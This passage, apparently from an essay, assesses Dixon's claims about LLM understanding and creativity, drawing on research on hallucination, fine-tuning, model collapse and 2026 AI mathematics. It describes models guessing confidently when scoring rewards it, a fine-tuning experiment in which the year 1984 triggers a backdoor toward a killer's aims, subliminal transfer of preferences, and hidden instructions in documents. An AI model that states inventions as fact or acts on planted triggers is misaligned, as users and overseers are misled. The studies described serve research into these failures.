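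Dixon accurately describes leakage as an inappropriate inference from learned associations. But people show a similar effect in priming experiments, where seeing one word changes how they respond to related words afterwards. Gonen and colleagues mention priming as related to leakage. Leakage therefore shows that associations can mislead a model, but not whether the model has anything besides associations.

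### Why models make things up

Following Gary Marcus, Dixon says that over-generalizations of this kind cause a good number of hallucinations, which are false or invented statements that a model presents as fact. The school bus driver example isn't a hallucination, because the man is imaginary. Still, Gonen and colleagues suggest that a strong association could make a model ignore a more relevant part of a question and answer wrongly. That makes Marcus's view plausible, but their study doesn't measure how many hallucinations begin this way.

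Kalai, Nachum and colleagues give a different account in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, which OpenAI published in September 2025. Some facts, such as birthdays, follow no pattern, so a model can't work them out from other facts. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear there only once, Kalai and colleagues expect a model that has just finished that training to get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong.

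Later training and testing reward guessing. Suppose a right answer earns one point, while a wrong answer or "I don't know" earns nothing. A guess with a 10% chance of being right is worth 0.1 points on average, so guessing is always a better choice than saying "I don't know". If a wrong answer loses three points instead, the same guess is worth 0.1 − (0.9 × 3) = −2.6 points, and answering is the better choice only when the model has more than a 75% chance of being right.

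Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully*, tested a remedy by training small models to prefer a right answer to "I don't know", and "I don't know" to a wrong answer. On problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, the most cautious setting cut wrong answers from 79.1% to 8.9%, while right answers fell by only 3.1 percentage points. (Giving partial credit for "I don't know" was less reliable, because a model could learn to give that answer every time.) The models could evidently learn to distinguish many of their bad answers from their good ones, which over-generalization alone wouldn't lead anyone to expect.

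The two accounts are compatible. GPT-3's tendency to always answer explains why it gave any name for 1600, and its associations may explain why that name was Elizabeth I rather than, say, Shakespeare.

How often models invent things depends heavily on the model. *Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (2026) reports that a small model that runs on the user's device invented answers to 69% of 110 questions with a false premise, such as questions about things that don't exist. The rates for three comparable models were about 26%, 13% and 7%. The worst model was still able to refuse, since it declined 31% of the false-premise questions and under 1% of the sound ones.

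Asking a model to check the question first may not help much. *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (2026) used real Reddit questions, half of which had a false premise. When asked whether the questions were sound, one small model gave an average score of 0.93 to the sound questions and 0.84 to those with a false premise.

### The owls and the dates

Dixon's last two examples come from work by the AI safety researcher Owain Evans and his colleagues. Dixon describes both in terms of prompts, but they depend on fine-tuning.

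In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud, Le and colleagues instructed a model to love owls and had it write lists of numbers. They removed anything that wasn't a number and fine-tuned another copy of the original model on the lists. That copy named the owl as its favorite animal about 60% of the time, up from 12%. The preference didn't carry over when the researchers put the lists into a prompt instead, or generally between models with different starting parameters.

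Dixon connects this result with his argument about tokens, saying that the right "string of numbers" can alter a model because tokens are numeric vectors. He seems to have confused the lists' ordinary written numbers with the vectors that represent tokens inside a model.

The dates come from *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors* (2025), by Betley, Cocola and colleagues. They fine-tuned a model to behave like the friendly Terminator of the later films. When a prompt gave the year as 1984, the year the first film came out, the model adopted the aims of that film's killer. Typing "1984" into an ordinary chatbot would not have this effect, because the change depended on the earlier fine-tuning.

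Dixon admits that the method is "a bit more complex" than his description, but the part he leaves out determines who could do it. Anyone can write a prompt, while fine-tuning requires access to the model or influence over its training data. His other worry, that someone could hide instructions in a document for a chatbot to read, does concern prompts, and it doesn't depend on either experiment.

### Blind trust

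Dixon concludes that nobody should trust chatbots blindly, and the evidence supports him. *Confidently Wrong, Silently So* found that the on-device model it tested was almost 100% confident in both its right and wrong answers, so a user couldn't use its confidence to decide which answers to check.

His October 2025 Mind Matters article on abuse gives a good example of the cost of such errors. Judge Michael Wilner imposed $31,000 in sanctions on two law firms whose AI-generated briefs cited cases that didn't exist. He had found the briefs persuasive until he looked up the cases. Other examples in the article, such as the wrongful arrests, have little to do with language models.

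How far to trust a source depends on how often it is wrong, whether its errors come with any warning, and how serious a mistake would be, not on whether it understands anything. People sensibly trust a pocket calculator with sums although it understands nothing, while a swindler may understand his victims very well and still not deserve their trust. The lawyers should therefore have checked their citations even if the chatbot had understood every word.

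Dixon's further claim, that abuse is the real danger and superintelligent AI is a fantasy, does depend on his view of what machines can be. If a model can't have goals in any sense that matters, harm has to come from the people who use it. The Terminator experiment doesn't fit that view well. Betley and colleagues trained the model only on the friendly character's behavior, and it produced the killer's aims from what it had already learned about the films. They were looking for such an effect, but a developer with no bad intentions could cause one by accident.

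## Have language models reasoned or created anything new?

Dixon argues against machine creativity in a May 2024 article for Mind Matters, where he calls LLMs "regurgitation machines". He says they often produce something unexpected because developers add some randomness to the output, and that a model's new connections are accidents of that randomness. He also says that a model retains the average of its training text and therefore helps weak performers more than strong ones, and that models get worse when they are trained on text that models wrote.

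Dixon distinguishes surprise from creativity. Rolling a pair of sixes five times in a row would be surprising, since the odds are about one in 60 million, but it wouldn't be creative. He reserves that word for "seeing" new and interesting connections, which is a reasonable standard for models.

### What the randomness does

The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell gives an example in The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence*: "The professor gave the student a lower grade than he". The next word is likely to be "deserved" or "expected" and very unlikely to be "grapes". Suppose a model gives these three words the probabilities in the second column below and all other words a probability of zero.

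| Next word | Model's probability | More randomness | Randomness off |
|---|---|---|---|
| deserved | 60% | 52% | 100% |
| expected | 39% | 42% | 0% |
| grapes | 1% | 7% | 0% |

Normally the software picks a word at random, using the probabilities in the second column. Developers can change these probabilities with a setting called temperature. At a temperature of 2, the software takes the square root of each probability and rescales the results to add up to 100%, which gives the third column (rounded). If the randomness is turned off, the software always picks the most likely word.

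Dixon writes that new connections come from "randomly altering the relationships" learned in training, but sampling doesn't change those relationships. It picks among words the model has already rated, and making it more random mostly produces more words that the model rated as unlikely.

A model can also write something new with the randomness off, when it always picks the most likely next token. If someone asks it for a letter from a beekeeper in Delft about a neighbor's drone, it will almost certainly write one that nobody has written before. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁹⁴ different sequences of 20 tokens. Most are gibberish, but the sensible ones still far outnumber all the sentences people have ever written.

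"Regurgitation" does describe some of what models produce. McCoy, Smolensky and colleagues (2023) found in *How Much Do Language Models Copy From Their Training Data?* that early models occasionally reproduced passages of more than 1,000 words. But the overall structure of the models' sentences was at least as novel as that of human writing.

### The average and the right answer

Dixon describes the average as "that which occurs most often in a context", but the qualifier "in a context" weakens his point considerably. A model that predicts text well has to match the quality of the essay it is continuing, so it can't simply learn one average for everything. His argument about sameness is stronger. In *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity of novel content*, Doshi and Hauser (2024) found that readers rated stories more highly when the writers had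 received story ideas from an AI, but those stories were also more alike.

Dixon leaves out reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that rewards success. Suppose a model tries a hard sum ten times and gets it wrong nine times, always with the same common mistake. A program gives the right answer a score of 1 and each wrong answer 0, for an average of 0.1. It then adjusts the model according to how far each score is from that average. The right answer, at +0.9, becomes more likely, and the wrong ones, at −0.1 each, become less likely. After many rounds, the model usually gets the sum right. If it had only learned to imitate its ten attempts, it would still get the sum wrong nine times in ten.

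The Chinese company DeepSeek (2025) reported in *DeepSeek-R1* that this training raised one model's score on the 2024 AIME competition from 15.6% to 71.0%. The model had not first been trained on worked examples of reasoning.

Researchers disagree about how much such training adds. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (2025), Yue, Chen and colleagues gave models many attempts at each problem. The versions without reinforcement learning solved at least as many problems as the versions with it, so the training may have made the models reliable at solving problems they could already solve occasionally. Even so, a model that reliably gives an answer it used to give rarely, because that answer is correct, isn't holding on to the average.

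### Who gains from AI help

Dixon says research shows that weak performers gain the most from AI, but he names no study. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2023) is good evidence for his claim. It followed 5,179 customer support agents, some of whom got an AI tool that suggested replies. The tool raised the number of problems solved per hour by 14% on average and by 34% among new and low-skilled agents, but it made little difference to the most skilled.

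The result fits Dixon's explanation, but it could also mean that the tool was passing on the habits of the best agents, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues found signs of this. A weak agent would gain more than a strong one whether the tool's advice was average or excellent.

Weaker performers don't always gain the most from AI. Google DeepMind (2026) reported in *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone* that eight weeks of teacher-led work with an AI tutor raised math scores by 0.26 standard deviations, more than a year of typical progress, and that stronger students gained most. The trial measured what students learned, not the quality of work done with a model's help, so it doesn't contradict the study of support agents. But it counts against the idea that larger gains for weaker performers follow from the mathematics of averages.

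### Models that learn from models

Solid research supports Dixon's warning about decay. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) trained successive generations of a small language model, each on text written by the previous one. By the ninth generation, a prompt about medieval architecture produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colors.

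Rare things disappear first. If a fact appears in one sentence in 1,000, a sample of 1,000 sentences has about a 37% chance of missing it, in which case the next model can't learn it.

Keeping the human text in the training data limits model collapse. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) analyzed a simple statistical model. If each generation's data replaces the last, the error after ten generations is ten times the original error. If the new data is added to the old, the error never exceeds about 1.64 times the original, however many generations follow. Shumailov and colleagues also found much less damage when they kept a tenth of the original data. These results are presumably consistent with Dixon's warning, which applies only if people stop valuing what humans write.

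Reinforcement learning complicates his warning, because a model trained this way learns from its own output and improves. Unlike in the case he warns about, something outside the model checks which answers are right.

### A walk along the edges

In 2026 AI models began to solve famous open problems in mathematics. One of these results shows what a new idea from a model can look like.

An ant on a cube can walk along the edges from any corner to any other in at most three steps. A cube has six faces and three dimensions, and 6 − 3 = 3. In 1957 Warren Hirsch proposed that the same rule holds for every flat-sided shape in any number of dimensions: with n faces and d dimensions, n − d steps are always enough. Francisco Santos refuted this in 2010 with a shape that needs about 5% more, according to Huiberts, in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*

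That left a looser version, the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, which allowed many more steps as long as their number stayed below some fixed polynomial, such as n³d². In *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News*, Kalai (2026) recalls running an open online collaboration that failed in 2010 to prove or disprove it. Huiberts writes that some experts expected it to be true and some false, while most wouldn't have bet on it.

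On 24 November 2026, OpenAI released a disproof by one of its models. The model had constructed a family of shapes in which the longest walk eventually exceeds any polynomial. An ordinary step crosses an edge, which is a one-dimensional face. The model also proved, beyond what the question required, that the walk in these shapes is still too long if a single step can cross a face of much higher dimension, even when that dimension slowly increases with the number of faces.

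Huiberts accepted the proof without reading it because it had passed a check in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can verify every step of an argument.

The proof implies that the textbook form of the simplex method, a standard way of solving planning problems, can't be fast in every case. That form moves from corner to corner. Huiberts had already helped to show that a version with slightly shifted limits is fast, so the shift provably helps. The proof won't affect airlines' planning, because its smallest shape reportedly has 10 to the power of 10¹⁹ dimensions and practical software doesn't follow the textbook form.

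*OpenAI's AI Disproves the Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture in a 57-Page Preprint* (Faisal, 2026) describes a result that is hard to call regurgitation, because there was no existing answer to repeat. Chance in sampling doesn't explain it either, since a 57-page proof would be very unlikely to pass a proof checker by luck.

Four days earlier, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he made with Claude. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, concerns the distribution of prime numbers. Several independent checking programs accepted the proof, according to the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

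These successes were part of a wider trend. djbinder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and found that 32 of the top 100 had been solved in six months, more than from 1992 to 2025. Tao (2026), in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, published a declaration in which 25 Fields Medal winners criticize AI companies but agree that LLMs "can solve major outstanding problems in many fields of mathematics".

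The mathematician Roman Sauer gives perhaps the most useful testimony on creativity, in Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026). Sauer's favorite trick is to replace one kind of geometrical object with another from a different branch of mathematics. OpenAI's October solutions used this trick, along with two papers that built on it, on two problems that Sauer says "could not be farther apart". He called the solutions "deeply creative". Humans devised the trick, and the model had presumably read about it, but finding that it fits two unrelated problems is the sort of new and interesting connection that Dixon says models make only by accident.

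### Search, checking and insight

A sceptic can accept all these theorems and still deny that the models had any insight, since they may have made a great many attempts and a checker threw out the bad ones. Dixon anticipated this argument when he described LLM creativity as "throwing stuff at the wall".

The October results give this some support. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI posed about 4,000 problems, released results on 372, and counted 63% of those as fully solved. The solved problems are roughly 6% of those posed, so readers who see only the successes get too flattering a picture, as they did with The Economist's interview.

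But a checker can only reject. Suppose that a proof takes 50 steps and that there are ten possible moves at each. There are then 10⁵⁰ sequences to check, far too many for any computer, so whatever proposes the moves has to be much better than chance. Leech and colleagues put the computing cost of each October result at very roughly $100 to $1,000, which doesn't leave room for blind search. And only 42% of the results came with a complete Lean proof. (OpenAI had withdrawn three by 10 October, and 14 others had needed repairs.)

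Counterexamples made up only 21% of the October results, though they might seem the easiest results to find by searching, since a single case can refute a general rule. In djbinder's larger comparison, they made up a fifth of AI results on the top 300 problems and a quarter of human results over the past decade.

The sceptic has a stronger case on understanding. Bessis (2026) opens *The fall of the theorem economy* with the mathematician Bill Thurston's view that mathematics produces "clarity and understanding. Not theorems, by themselves". By that standard, the Riemann proof is still unfinished. It consists of 17 million lines of code, and when Alpöge tried to turn it into ordinary mathematical writing, he got more than 250,000 pages of what he called an "unreadable travesty of slop", according to Romero (2026) in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*.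 Torres (2026) points out in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* that the checks establish that the theorem is true without explaining why.

This is consistent with Dixon's claim that language models don't understand, at least for that proof, but it doesn't support his claims about accidents and averages. Other AI proofs have been easier to learn from. In May 2026, OpenAI published a counterexample to a conjecture about distances between points that had been open since 1946. A week later, people had adapted its main technique to disprove another major conjecture, according to The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems and mathematicians have mixed feelings*.

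### Whose discovery was it?

It can be hard to tell whether an idea came from the model. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that about 950 Claude agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found a new enzyme system resembling CRISPR, the bacterial defense that biologists use to edit genes. Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, said it was "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work that a team there had shared with Claude.

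According to CNN's *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (2026), Rodríguez Mestre didn't allege deliberate copying and thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than Anthropic suggested. Anthropic told The New York Times that Claude doesn't train on users' conversations and that its biology team can't see them. As of early October, nobody knew what the enzymes do.

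If Rodríguez Mestre is right, people supplied much of the direction, and the case is poor evidence of machine creativity. If the Copenhagen work somehow reached the model, "regurgitation" would be a fair word. Either way, the dispute supports Dixon on this discovery and is a reason to ask about the others. Alpöge guided Claude for months and credits it with a crucial suggestion late in the argument, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), so that proof belongs to both. In *Open Problems*, Epoch AI declines to credit AI with one solution because the solution's authors couldn't separate their own reasoning from the model's. OpenAI hasn't said how much people steered the Hirsch disproof.

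Two groups can have the same idea without copying, however. Verdugo (2026) got the proof in *The Strong Secretary Conjecture is True for Linear Matroids* from ChatGPT-6 Astra at 1:02 a.m. on 15 September. Another group posted the same result, by an essentially identical approach, on the 16th, so the model can't have copied their paper.

### One use or many

In October 2025 Dixon wrote in Mind Matters that there are no "universal" AIs. His examples were programs that recognize faces, help with diagnoses or recommend products, and he said engineers build and train each one "for that one use". He was right about those programs. He extended the point to chatbots because OpenAI publishes several models and has trained some to do well in math or science contests.

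A company can sell several models that are each good at many things. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026), the engineer Jarred Sumner describes using Claude to move about 535,000 lines of code from one programming language to another in 11 days. *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (Artificial Analysis, November 2026) tested general-purpose language models on work further from text, controlling a simulated humanoid in ten tasks. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts.

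A model can have general ability and still be better at some tasks than others. In The Yale Review, Mitchell calls current AI "jagged" because skill at one task is a poor guide to skill at a similar one. She cites an Apple study that added irrelevant details to school maths problems. In one, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, five of them rather small. The size doesn't affect the total of 190, but all the models did substantially worse on problems like this than on the plain versions. In *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, Williams (2026) wonders whether models might solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding.

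The unevenness of models' abilities supports a modest version of Dixon's claim, that success in one field is no reason to trust a model in another. The humanoid, for example, failed 39 times. But a program built for one use could not have attempted the tasks.
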